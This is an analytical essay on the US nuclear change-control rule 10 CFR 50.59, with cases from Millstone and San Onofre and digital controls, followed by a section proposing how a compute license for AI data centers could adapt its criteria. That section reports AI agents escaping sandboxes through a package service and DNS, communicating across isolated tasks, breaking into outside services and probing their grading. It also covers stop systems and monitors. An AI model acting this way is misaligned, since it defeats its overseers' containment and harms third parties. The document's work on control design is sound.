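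The NRC's proposed new paragraph, 50.59(e), would let a company use overall measures of risk to show that an increase is minimal. For existing plants, these would be the core damage frequency and the large early release frequency, which St. Lucie's license also uses for fire protection. The company's risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The change would also have to maintain safety margins and defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection. The other six criteria would stay in place.

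Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 per year, and one kind of accident accounts for 1 percent of that. A change that doubled the frequency of that accident would far exceed the present 10 percent limit. But it would raise the core damage frequency by only 1 percent, or one in 10 million per year, so it might well pass under the new paragraph. A change that made an accident more frequent could also pass if it improved the emergency equipment enough to keep the core damage frequency from rising much.

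The new route would be optional, and companies could still use judgment and the existing thresholds for criteria (i) and (ii). Because a company could choose whichever route allowed its change, the proposal could only increase the number of changes made without prior approval.

The NRC had refused a similar request in 1999. Commenters wanted to use the risk values in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the agency's guidance on risk-based changes to a plant's licensing basis. The NRC replied that it had written the guide for changes its staff would review, and that 50.59 would need more fundamental revision before it could use those values. It also pointed out that 50.59 deals with the accidents in a plant's design basis, while the guide's risk figures include more severe ones.

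The NRC now argues that risk assessment has matured and that the agency already relies on it in inspections, maintenance and fire protection. It says risk figures would supplement the existing accident analysis without replacing it, and that a very small increase in calculated risk would not undermine that analysis. This is a fair answer to the point about severe accidents but a weaker one to the point about staff review, because under the proposal the NRC would have reviewed the company's model but not the particular change.

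Under the second part of the proposal, a company could set up a program for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, which broadly means checking that a computer model solves its equations correctly, comparing its results with real data, and estimating how far off it could be. If the NRC approved the program for a particular method of evaluation, the company could change that method without further approval, as long as the new version met the program's standards. In the containment example, the company could then adopt a better method that lowered the calculated peak from 45 to 40 psig.

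The NRC's main argument is that the present rule discourages companies from adopting better tools. Computers and data have improved greatly since companies wrote their original safety analyses, but a company may have to apply for a license amendment to use a more accurate model. The agency adds that the US Food and Drug Administration has moved toward judging how organizations establish that their models are credible. The NRC also expects the change to help new reactor designs, which have little operating data at first and will need updated methods as more data become available.

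The NRC's own reasoning from 1999 is an argument against the 2026 proposal to relax control of methods. Five commenters argued at the time that 50.59 should not control methods at all, because the limits were already conservative. The NRC disagreed. It had just decided to let companies go right up to the barrier limits under criterion (vii), and it considered control of methods essential given that flexibility. The 2026 proposal would keep the flexibility, so a company could gain room below a limit with a new calculation and then use that room by changing the plant, without prior approval of either step.

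Whether this is safe depends on how well the approved programs work. The NRC proposes to approve a separate program for each method of evaluation, because the physics and the uncertainties differ so much between methods. That is a real safeguard, although the agency would judge each program before seeing the models that program would later produce.

Supporters of the package see less conservatism as a benefit. One, quoted in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, asked for 30 more days to comment because of the rule's length and importance. McGuire, summarizing the alliance's comment on the whole package, wrote that the NRC must keep adequate guardrails as it becomes more efficient and avoid contradictions with the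 other rules it is revising at the same time.

The package was still a proposal when the original comment period closed on August 31, 2026. The 1999 criteria apply until a final rule takes effect.

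## When licensees judged their own changes: Millstone, San Onofre and digital controls

The company that wants a change is the first to apply 50.59 to it, so the rule works only if the company notices when it departs from its safety analysis report. At Millstone Unit 1 in Waterford, Connecticut, plant staff departed from the report at most refuelings for almost 17 years without writing an evaluation. The case led the NRC to look for similar departures at other plants and, eventually, to rewrite the rule.

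### Millstone's refueling outages

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, but less over time. During refueling, the staff move some or all of the fuel into a pool of water, and the pool's cooling system must remove the heat. Millstone's safety analysis report covered two cases. In the normal case, the staff moved part of the core 150 hours after shutdown, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the "emergency" or "abnormal" case, they moved the whole core after 250 hours, and the pool also needed the shutdown cooling system, which ordinarily cools the reactor.

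According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), plant staff began moving the whole core less than 250 hours after shutdown in ten refueling outages between 1974 and 1991, and in seven of those they began before 150 hours. In another outage they moved part of the core before 150 hours. The fuel was therefore hotter than the company's analysis assumed, and in most of these outages it gave off more heat than the pool's heat exchangers were designed to remove. The staff made up the difference with the shutdown cooling system, and from 1980 they ran the two systems together without a written procedure.

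The pool never exceeded its design limit of 150°F, and the NRC found no actual safety consequences. But the company had not done the analysis that would have shown this in advance, and the NRC concluded that the company had acted in careless disregard of the requirements.

The NRC did not penalize Millstone for unloading the whole core every time, even though the safety analysis report called that case abnormal, because the agency could not establish that the company had committed to doing it rarely by using that word. An NRC survey (1996) found that most plants unloaded the whole core, and the agency thought the practice could make maintenance around the reactor vessel safer if the company had analyzed it properly. The start times were a violation because the report specified a start time in hours and the heat calculation depended on it.

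The practice became a public issue in August 1995, when George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC to shut the reactor down. According to the NRC's (1996) summary of the petition, they alleged that the company had knowingly violated its license for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments with false statements. The NRC's Inspector General investigated.

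In a November 1995 letter, NRC chairman Shirley Ann Jackson reported the Inspector General's findings to Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut (NRC, 1995). Regional staff had known that Millstone unloaded the whole core but said they had not known that this differed from the normal case in the safety analysis report. Headquarters staff had opportunities to evaluate the practice but did not. The Inspector General found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to cover anything up.

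One of those opportunities came in June 1988, when the company sought prior approval, through a license amendment, to store more fuel in the pool. It described the 150-hour and 250-hour cases as conservative assumptions and did not mention that it routinely started earlier. NRC staff assumed that the analysis covered actual conditions at the plant. The company's own reviewers had not asked whether it did, although they were working on the same pool and heat load.

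When the company finally reported the problem in 1993, it described a hypothetical unloading that began after 150 hours and left out at least seven outages in which unloading had started sooner. In 1994 the NRC treated the matter as a violation too minor to cite. It reopened the matter and cited the company in 1999, after its investigators established how often unloading had started early.

### What else the NRC found

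In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for wider failures at all three Millstone units. The largest part, $1 million, was for poor correction of problems, many of which its own staff had already identified. Another $500,000 was for inadequate engineering. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997), the company had changed designs without adequate safety evaluations, in some cases because the evaluations were too narrow, and had not updated its safety analysis report when it finished modifications.

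The steam generator replacement at Millstone Unit 2 shows how an engineer can miss an effect of a change. In 1992 the company calculated the pressure that a pipe break would produce inside the containment with the new generators in place. After an accident, operators have to keep the containment's hydrogen monitors isolated until the pressure falls below 10 psig. The company had told the NRC in 1984 that this would take about three hours. With the higher peak pressure after the modification, it would take 24 hours. Engineers who checked only whether the containment could withstand the new peak would not have noticed the longer delay in hydrogen monitoring.

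The NRC also found that the company had discriminated against some employees who raised concerns, including about design. It had fined the company three times for this since 1993. This matters because companies apply the rule themselves, and the employees who work with the equipment are often best placed to notice that the plant no longer matches the report.

A company team investigating why the safety analysis report for Millstone Unit 1 was inaccurate concluded that the same causes might exist at Millstone's other two units and at Haddam Neck, a nearby plant. The NRC's *Reactor Operation Inconsistent with the Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (1996) described this finding to every reactor operator in the country. By October 1996, the NRC (1996) had reported that it and the operators had found "numerous failures to conform" to safety analysis reports.

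The agency was partly to blame. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.71(e), requires companies to update the report periodically. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, her written vote on the lessons of Millstone, Commissioner Dicus (1997) wrote that the agency had failed to implement that regulation, for reasons that remained unclear to her. As a result, some plants had altered equipment to meet new safety requirements without adding the new equipment to the report. Because 50.59 covers only what the report describes, a company could later change that equipment without applying the rule.

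Some companies also removed material they considered unnecessary from their reports. NRC staff objected unless the removal followed from a change to the plant or its procedures. If a company could delete a description at will, it could also remove the equipment from the rule's coverage.

### Two readings of "may be increased"

The review that followed Millstone also showed that NRC staff and the industry disagreed about what 50.59 meant. At the time, a company needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, a paper from the agency's acting executive director to the commissioners, took this literally, saying that a change needed NRC review if it caused any increase, "however slight", or if there was any doubt about whether it did.

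Many companies instead followed NSAC-125, a 1989 industry guide. Under it, engineers could treat a probability as unchanged if the effect was too small or too uncertain for them to reasonably conclude that it had risen. A radiation dose could also rise above the figure in the safety analysis report, as long as it stayed within the limit that NRC staff had accepted when they reviewed the plant. If the report gave a dose of 50 rem and the staff had accepted up to 75, the company could go to 74 without an amendment under the industry's reading, but needed one to go to 51 under the staff's. Thompson warned that companies following the guide on doses could face enforcement action.

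The staff insisted on the strict reading because they thought the rule's wording required it, though they did not think tiny increases mattered much. Thompson acknowledged that a negligible increase could not have affected the NRC's decision to license a plant, and that past practice had not counted such increases. The staff also considered the industry's guide generally sound, and their inspections had found better evaluations since companies began to use it. But they had declined to endorse it, so for eight years many companies had relied on a guide that the NRC thought inconsistent with the rule.

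In one of Thompson's examples, a plant's design required its safety equipment to withstand objects thrown by a tornado. A company proposed a change that would leave one piece of equipment unable to do so. It argued that the change needed no approval because the probability of damage was below one in 10 million, the same cutoff used to set the tornado speed for the plant's design. NRC staff disagreed because the design required physical protection, not a low probability of damage. If the original design had set a limit on that probability, the company would have been right.

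The staff also wanted 50.59 to cover some delayed repairs. If a company found degraded equipment and did not repair it at the first suitable outage, the delay would count as a "de facto change" that needed an evaluation. If the evaluation showed that the condition needed approval, the plant could normally keep running as long as the necessary equipment still worked and the company applied for an amendment within days. Once the plant shut down, however, it could not restart until the company fixed the problem or the NRC approved the condition.

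### The 1999 rewrite

In the spring of 1997, the NRC published the staff's positions for comment as *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*. Many of the comments strongly opposed them. The staff concluded that new guidance could settle some disagreements but that others required a change to the rule. In March 1998, the commissioners told the staff to draft a change that allowed "minimal" increases, specifying that minimal meant more than negligible.

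In its October 1998 proposal, the NRC warned that interpreting the rule too strictly would make companies and its own staff spend their time on inconsequential changes, while setting the threshold too high could let companies erode safety margins without review, "particularly from the cumulative effect of more than one change". By the time it adopted the final rule a year later, the NRC had concluded that the strict reading had burdened the industry with "no clear safety benefits". The industry had also complained that companies dropped beneficial changes to avoid applying for amendments.

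Sixty organizations and individuals commented on the proposal, including 35 utilities that ran power reactors, the Nuclear Energy Institute and several suppliers, but only six private individuals. Forty commenters endorsed the institute's views. The NRC did not accept all of those views, but there was little organized opposition to them.

In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself. The title comes from a 1987 remark by an NRC chief. POGO complained that NRC managers had accepted all 25,000 of the industry's opinions on new technical specifications over the objections of their own staff. It also cited a 1993 Inspector General report in which inspectors said they had been dissuaded from finding violations. The 1999 rule, with its minimal-increase standard, came three years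 after POGO's report and gave companies more of the discretion that POGO said the NRC was not adequately supervising.

The new rule replaced the old test with the eight criteria and dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", but "minimal" was hard to define. In *Plans for Final Rule*, Travers (1999), the NRC's executive director, told the commissioners that engineers who relied on judgment could not in practice distinguish a negligible increase from a minimal one. The staff had tried and failed to find a number that would work for all accidents and malfunctions. The Nuclear Energy Institute did not intend to change the "negligible" standard in its guide. The limits that companies now use when they calculate a frequency or likelihood appeared in the institute's guide in November 2000.

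The NRC also had to replace the old test for a reduction in the "margin of safety". It rejected controlling every input to the safety analyses because that would have given each input the force of a technical specification. It also rejected many commenters' proposal to drop the test altogether, because the technical specifications varied too much from plant to plant for the agency to rely on them alone.

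The institute proposed protecting only the design limits of the barriers around the radioactive material. NRC staff thought this too narrow and proposed also covering the systems that protect the barriers, but identifying the minimum performance of every such system proved difficult. The final rule protects the barrier limits, as the institute had suggested, but requires companies to consider how any change, including one to a supporting system such as a pump, would affect those limits. The rule also controls the methods of calculation.

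The rewrite settled the threshold for approval, but the staff at Millstone Unit 1 had not compared their refueling practice with any threshold, and they could have continued it under the new rule. The NRC's other responses were better suited to that failure. It began special inspections in which NRC engineers and design specialists from outside firms compared plants with their original designs and safety analysis reports. The first three plants were St. Lucie, Three Mile Island and Washington Nuclear Project-2, according to the NRC (1997). The agency also required every power plant operator to explain how it controlled its design and configuration.

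### San Onofre's steam generators

Southern California Edison applied the rule at San Onofre, in California, but the equipment still failed. The company installed new steam generators in Unit 2 and then Unit 3 around 2010. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water outside them. The tubes are part of the barrier that keeps radioactive coolant inside the plant. Edison obtained amendments to the related technical specifications and made most of the change under 50.59.

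On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked after less than a year of operation, and the operators shut the reactor down. Many tubes had vibrated, rubbed against each other and worn thin. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which designed the new generators, had used a computer model that underestimated the speed of the steam flowing around the tubes. Unit 2 was already shut for refueling and never restarted. In June 2013 Edison announced that it would retire both reactors.

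Many people asked afterwards whether Edison should have applied for an amendment for the whole replacement. The answer depends on whether its 50.59 evaluation was correct, not on whether an NRC review would have found the design fault. An evaluation can be right or wrong about the need for approval whether or not the equipment is sound.

The guidance that companies were using seems partly responsible for the problems with the evaluation. In March 2015 the NRC completed a review of lessons from San Onofre, which found that the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide needed to clarify when a new method of evaluation requires approval, the subject of criterion (viii). The NRC explained in its 2019 guidance that the problem was an example of changes that needed no approval. This example conflated the rule's two separate routes for changing a method by allowing a revised method if its results were essentially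 the same as, or more conservative than, those of the previous revision or of another method the NRC had accepted.

An engineer who followed the example could also have compared the new results with the wrong baseline. Suppose a plant's safety analysis report uses the first version of a method, and the supplier has since issued three more, each of which lowers the calculated peak pressure by 0.8 percent. An engineer who compared the fourth version with the third would find a difference of only 0.8 percent and might well accept the results as essentially the same. But the fourth version's result is 2.4 percent lower than that of the version in the report, which might be enough to need approval. The NRC specified in a December 2016 draft of the guidance that companies must compare a revised method with the one currently described in the report.

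The NRC endorsed the guide with that example in November 2000 and did not issue the clarification until May 2019. For more than 18 years, an engineer could have followed the endorsed guidance and still broken the NRC's rule. According to the draft, staff noticed the problem while reviewing companies' screenings and evaluations.

It is much less clear that an amendment would have saved the plant. An application under criterion (viii) would have required NRC staff to review the changed method, but the fault lay in the supplier's prediction of steam speed and vibration, which that review might not have covered. At Millstone in 1988, the staff had relied on the company's description of its own refueling practice. The staff do sometimes run independent calculations, most notably of radiation doses after an accident, and a similar check on the steam flow might have exposed the error. An application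 would also have let the public request a hearing, and outside experts might have raised questions about the larger number of tubes in the new design. None of this makes it likely that a review would have caught the fault.

The NRC's Inspector General reported in October 2014 that the agency's inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009, before the new generators entered service, to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation. A more thorough inspection might have led Edison to apply for an amendment, but it would not necessarily have revealed the vibration problem.

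### Digital controls

Much of the equipment that controls American reactors was originally analog. Spare parts have become hard to find and maintenance more expensive, so companies have good reasons to install digital replacements, which may also be more reliable. Digital replacements pose a problem under 50.59 because a plant's safety analysis treats redundant trains of equipment as independent. If the trains all run the same software, a single error could disable them all at once, which engineers call a software common cause failure.

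Suppose each of two independent analog trains has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. The chance that both fail is one in a million. A company replaces them with digital trains that are just as reliable individually, but there is a one in 100,000 chance that a shared software error stops both. The chance that both fail is now about 11 times as high, although testing either train alone would show no change.

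Digital equipment can also combine functions that used to be separate. If one processor replaces two controllers, a fault in it may cause two systems to malfunction at the same time. The plant's safety analysis may cover each failure alone but not both at once, and the combination could meet criterion (v) or (vi).

In 1995 the NRC advised companies to seek approval if they were uncertain whether a digital replacement would increase the probability or consequences of an accident, or create a new type of malfunction. They did not need approval if they were uncertain only about how much the new system would improve on the old one. Because it is hard to prove that software contains no errors, a cautious engineer following this advice might have sought approval for almost every digital replacement for a safety system.

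The industry produced more detailed guidance in 2002, and the NRC endorsed it with qualifications. By 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute itself had acknowledged in a draft replacement that companies had not applied the 2002 guidance consistently or thoroughly, and that the NRC had become concerned.

The July 2018 draft, which the NRC (2018) annotated with comments, would have added an appendix on digital changes to the main guide. It relied on the idea that companies could discount a software common cause failure if its likelihood was "sufficiently low". To qualify, the likelihood had to be much lower than that of failures the plant's safety analysis considers, such as the random failure of one component, and comparable to that of other shared faults the analysis leaves out, such as design flaws and errors in maintenance or calibration.

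The institute also wanted to make clear that digital changes are not automatically adverse at the screening stage. Its list of changes that might screen out included replacing knobs and switches with a touch screen. This was looser than the 2000 guide, which had listed changes to the interface between operators and equipment among the fundamental changes that screen in.

NRC staff objected that some of the draft's worked examples concluded that a digital change "screens out", although each example dealt with only one aspect of the change, such as the use of software or the combination of components. The staff wanted these examples to conclude only that the change "does not screen in" for that aspect, since another aspect might still be adverse. They also objected that some examples relied entirely on whether a malfunction would have a new result. A change that creates no new result can still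 need approval if it makes a malfunction more likely. The staff thought that the draft's discussion of "different result" went beyond digital equipment and that any such revision belonged in the main guide, where it would apply to every kind of change.

In May 2018 the NRC had already issued guidance on how a company could show that a shared software failure was sufficiently unlikely. The company qualitatively assesses the design's features, the quality of its development process, and its operating history. If these together support the conclusion, the company can make the change without an amendment, unless the change meets one of the criteria for another reason. The NRC did not intend this guidance for replacing the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down, or the system that starts the emergency equipment.

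In June 2020 the NRC endorsed a revised version of the institute's appendix, with some clarifications. The NRC and the institute had taken about 18 years from the first detailed guidance to agree on how to apply the rule to digital equipment. Much of the difficulty comes from the software. A company can test a few hundred relays and estimate how often they fail, but a software error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure only under certain conditions. Engineers therefore have to judge how carefully the program was written, and competent engineers may disagree.

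### How inspectors check the companies' decisions

The NRC reviews only a sample of the companies' decisions. Each site is typically inspected about every three years, and each inspection covers 6 to 12 evaluations, or two to four a year. Inspectors can choose the evaluations that matter most for safety, so the sample is more useful than its size suggests. However, inspectors examined San Onofre's evaluation and missed its weaknesses.

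Reviewing a company's written evaluations also cannot reveal changes for which it wrote none. An inspector could have found Millstone's early unloadings only by comparing when the staff moved the fuel with the hours in the safety analysis report. NRC staff in the region knew about the unloadings and could have consulted the report. The special design inspections of the late 1990s made such comparisons, but they took a team of engineers and outside specialists, and the NRC planned to do them only periodically at selected plants.

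In 1999 the NRC cited Millstone for the early unloadings and classified the four violations together as Severity Level III, the third most severe of its four levels. Most of the violations were more than five years old, so the statute of limitations prevented a fine. The NRC said it would not have imposed one anyway, because the company had already paid the $2.1 million penalty, kept its reactors shut for about two years and replaced most of its management.

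In October 1996 the NRC revised its enforcement policy to address departures from safety analysis reports. The revision let the agency use discretion with violations involving old design problems and increase sanctions in other cases. The NRC depended on companies to find most of these old problems themselves, and a company that fears a large fine for a decades-old mistake has less reason to look for it.

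## What a compute license would measure changes against

The reactor rule can sort changes because every licensed plant has a safety analysis report to compare them with. At Millstone, anyone who checked the plant's report could see that the staff were unloading fuel too early. Data centers have no such document, so a compute license would first have to require one.

Suppose Congress created a license for data centers that train frontier models and required each operator to submit a safety analysis with its application. Like a reactor's safety analysis, it could begin by listing the events the operator has to prevent, such as the theft of a model's weights, and the controls that prevent each one. But it could not then calculate the harm those events would cause, as a reactor's analysis does. The operator would show that the controls work, and the regulator would decide whether working controls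 were enough to justify a license.

### OpenAI's escapes and what it changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a web post of November 18, 2026, covers much of what such an analysis would contain. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a detailed Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

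OpenAI tightened these controls after an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) wrote files to Artifactory, a service from which the test machines fetched software packages, and used those files to pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks. They then reached the internet through Artifactory. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that hundreds of agents took part and that they were trying to find out how the test graded them.

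In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped workloads that could run code or reach the internet and cleared them one at a time. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) stayed on hold.

A smaller escape followed on September 20, when an agent working on a training task that involved search sent a question to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

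Both escapes went through a supporting service, so an engineer who looked only at the sandbox, the restricted environment in which a model runs, would have found nothing wrong with it. The NRC similarly warned reactor engineers about equipment that has no safety role of its own but can affect equipment that does.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A sandbox limits what each model can touch, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack these layers. These models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing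 our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI says it relies on containment because, during research, it cannot yet count on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. A regulator would have even less basis for counting on alignment, so the functions in a license should hold even if the model misbehaves.

### Five design functions

For a data center, a drafter could choose design functions that an inspector can test without first deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. Five seem workable: capping the compute available to one run, protecting weights from theft, recording workloads, stopping a job when ordered to, and keeping models disconnected from outside networks during training.

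The cap is the easiest to put into numbers. The compute a run uses is the number of accelerators, times the peak throughput of each, times the fraction of that peak the job sustains, times the running time. An operator knows every term except the fraction, which depends on the customer's software. It could assume 100 percent, which can only overstate the total. Under that assumption, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP after 11.6 days, although a job that sustained 40 percent of peak would have performed only 4×10^25.

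One useful measure for weights is how long a thief would need to copy them over the network. OpenAI's framework for complying with European and Californian law lists encryption, approval by more than one person and limits on outbound traffic among its protections, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could carry them out in about four and a half hours, while a 10-megabit-per-second connection would need more than 18 days. In the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to stop the September job, the faster link could carry more than half of the file and the slower one less than 1 percent. A license could therefore require that copying the weights take many times longer than detecting and stopping the copying. That requirement would not stop an employee from copying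 the weights to a disk drive, so the operator would also need physical security and the rule about multiple approvals.

An inspector could measure record-keeping by the share of accelerator time that the logs attribute to an identified job and customer. Even a small gap can hide a lot of computation. At a 100,000-chip site, a 1 percent gap equals 1,000 chips running all year, or about 1.3×10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of peak. The logs also have to resist tampering, including by a model that has access to the machines. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what its agents do in reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use.

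Stopping a job takes time to decide and time to carry out. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central stop system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also halts if the stop system itself goes down. The system acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay arises because servers store a job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. In September, the stop took two and a half hours, and the technical delay can account for very little of that. OpenAI aims to stop a run if staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Applied strictly, that rule would have ended the September job about two hours earlier. A license should therefore limit the whole time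 from alert to halt, as a reactor's analysis does when it relies on operator action.

A license should also probably define a stop as cutting power or network access to the accelerators, which an operator can do whatever they are computing. Control Room connects research workloads in which a model generates output, including those that produce training material. Early in training, however, a model mostly reads text, and halting output might not halt that phase.

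Keeping models offline is the hardest function to measure, because a test can find a path to the internet but cannot prove that none exists. The best available measure is how much effort an attack needs. An operator could commit to running a standard attack, with a set model, number of agents and amount of compute, and report every path it finds. The license could also require that any path cross at least two independent layers, so that one mistake in a DNS setting would not open a path. As with digital controls at reactors, though, the layers might share software whose failure would disable them all.

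An operator that rents out its machines can cap, record and stop jobs, but the developer usually controls access to the weights and can read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. A license that bound only the operator would have to require it to impose the remaining duties on the developer by contract.

### The eight criteria, translated

The table converts each criterion of 50.59 into a question about a data center with these five functions.

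| 50.59 criterion | Version for a data center | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) More frequent accident | A listed event, such as an escape onto the internet, becomes more than minimally more frequent | No. There are no agreed frequencies |
| (ii) More likely malfunction | A control, such as the stop system, becomes more than minimally more likely to fail | Partly. Engineers can test for ordinary faults |
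| (iii) Worse accident | A listed event does more than minimally more harm to the public | No. Nothing corresponds to dose |
| (iv) Worse malfunction | The failure of a control does more than minimally more harm to the public | No, though data lost or time elapsed might stand in for harm |
| (v) New type of accident | An event becomes possible that the analysis does not cover | Yes |
| (vi) Malfunction with a new result | A control or supporting service can fail with a result the analysis does not cover | Mostly |
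| (vii) Limit on a barrier | The change exceeds or alters a limit on compute per run, outbound traffic or stopping time | Yes, once a license sets the limits |
| (viii) Method of evaluation | The operator counts compute or tests containment by a different method, and the results look better | Yes |

*This reference's own illustration. It is not a regulator's proposal.*

Criterion (v) would work well for compute licenses because it depends on whether the safety analysis covers an event, which engineers can often determine without knowing how often the event happens. For example, a safety analysis might treat each sandbox as separate, so its worst case is one agent escaping onto the internet. If the operator then connected all the sandboxes to one package service, hundreds of agents could plan an attack together, as they did in July. The analysis would not cover that event, so the change would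 need approval.

At reactors, the new accident also has to be about as likely as those already in the report. That condition is hard to apply to compute operators because the accident frequencies are missing. A drafter could replace it with an evidence test, under which an event would count as credible if it had happened at any developer or if an attack test had produced it. In 2026 that would have included agents using an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions, one of the cases Kapoor and Narayanan mention.

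The same package service illustrates criterion (vi). An engineer would expect that if it failed, jobs could not fetch software. In July it kept running for a while but was used as a message board and a way out, so the same service malfunctioned with a different result. I don't expect engineers to foresee every case like this, and the criterion covers only the cases they foresee.

Under criterion (vii), an operator could make changes that stay within a limit without prior approval. If a license allowed 60 seconds for a stop, an operator whose system takes 35 could let its servers store permissions for longer, raising its stop time to 50. It would need approval to reach 70, or to change the 60-second limit in either direction.

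Criterion (viii) may matter more for data centers than for reactors, because so many of the numbers depend on how the operator measures them. A ten-day job on 100,000 H100s, counted at peak throughput, uses 8.6×10^25 FLOP, close to a cap of 10^26. If the operator switches to counting the 40 percent of peak that the chips sustain, the total falls to 3.5×10^25, and the same job could run for 29 days before reaching the cap. The new count is more accurate, but it gives the operator more room under the cap without any physical change to the data center. Under the reactor rule, the operator would need approval for the new method unless the regulator had already approved it for the same use.

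Containment tests raise the same issue. If an operator replaced the model that plays the attacker with a cheaper one, the tests would probably find fewer paths to the internet, and the operator's report would look better. A stronger attacker would find more paths, so switching to one would be conservative and need no approval.

Criterion (ii) works for faults that engineers can reproduce. If a stop system works in 300 tests out of 300, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. They can also test monitors by planting examples of bad behavior. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, so operators will want monitors that use less. Suppose a new monitor catches 95 planted examples in 100 where the old one caught 98. The miss rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, more than the doubling that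 reactor guidance allows. But planted examples only test for the kinds of behavior that somebody thought of, and a model trying to evade the monitor may find a way that nobody anticipated.

Criteria (iii) and (iv) do not work for compute clusters because the reactor test for dose requires both a limit and a current calculated figure, and an operator has no accepted way to calculate that figure for its own cluster. OpenAI's legal framework does contain something like a limit, since it defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

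### Accidents without frequencies

The main objection to this is that AI has no list of evaluated accidents with known frequencies. One reply is that reactor engineers often lack good frequencies too, and usually rely on broad classes and judgment instead.

That reply shows that a rule can work without precise numbers, but not that the judgments would be any good. A reactor engineer who calls a pipe break very unlikely knows the steel, the pressure and the temperature, and can draw on decades of experience with similar pipes. If the judgment is wrong, the plant's analysis already includes the resulting pressure in the containment and the dose at the site boundary. An engineer who calls an escape from a sandbox very unlikely has no comparable model of what the AI system inside will try. Unlike a pipe, an AI system can search for weaknesses, and OpenAI's attacking agents found ways out that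 its engineers then had to close.

The record of AI accidents is also short and changes quickly. Models at OpenAI reached the internet without permission at least twice between July and September 2026, which would put such escapes in the most frequent class. But the company rebuilt its containment in between and again afterwards, so the count is weak evidence about its current systems. New models also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

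Part of a data center does behave like a reactor, in that engineers can analyze it without predicting what a model will do. A link of a given speed carries a known amount of data per hour, a scheduler either refuses an oversized job or does not, and a network map shows which machines can reach which others. Frequency classes could help there with hardware faults and configuration mistakes. For model behavior, it is safer to assume that a model will eventually try any path that exists, so analysts would only need to determine whether the path exists and what would block it. Security engineers already make this assumption about human attackers. It removes the need to estimate a frequency, but it would require approval for some changes that would never have caused trouble.

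The reply therefore supports using the broad classes, but not the 10 percent test or anything else that needs a starting figure. A drafter might keep criterion (i) only for changes, such as restoring live internet access to training jobs, that plainly move an event into a more frequent class.

### Safety cases and how they change

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is the nearest thing AI developers have to a safety analysis report. Mark and Scher want developers to make one for a model's release before they start developing the model, which is difficult because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. The developer can describe the containment, the monitoring and the stop system at that point, and a compute license could use those parts as a baseline.

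In September 2026 OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. The research head or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

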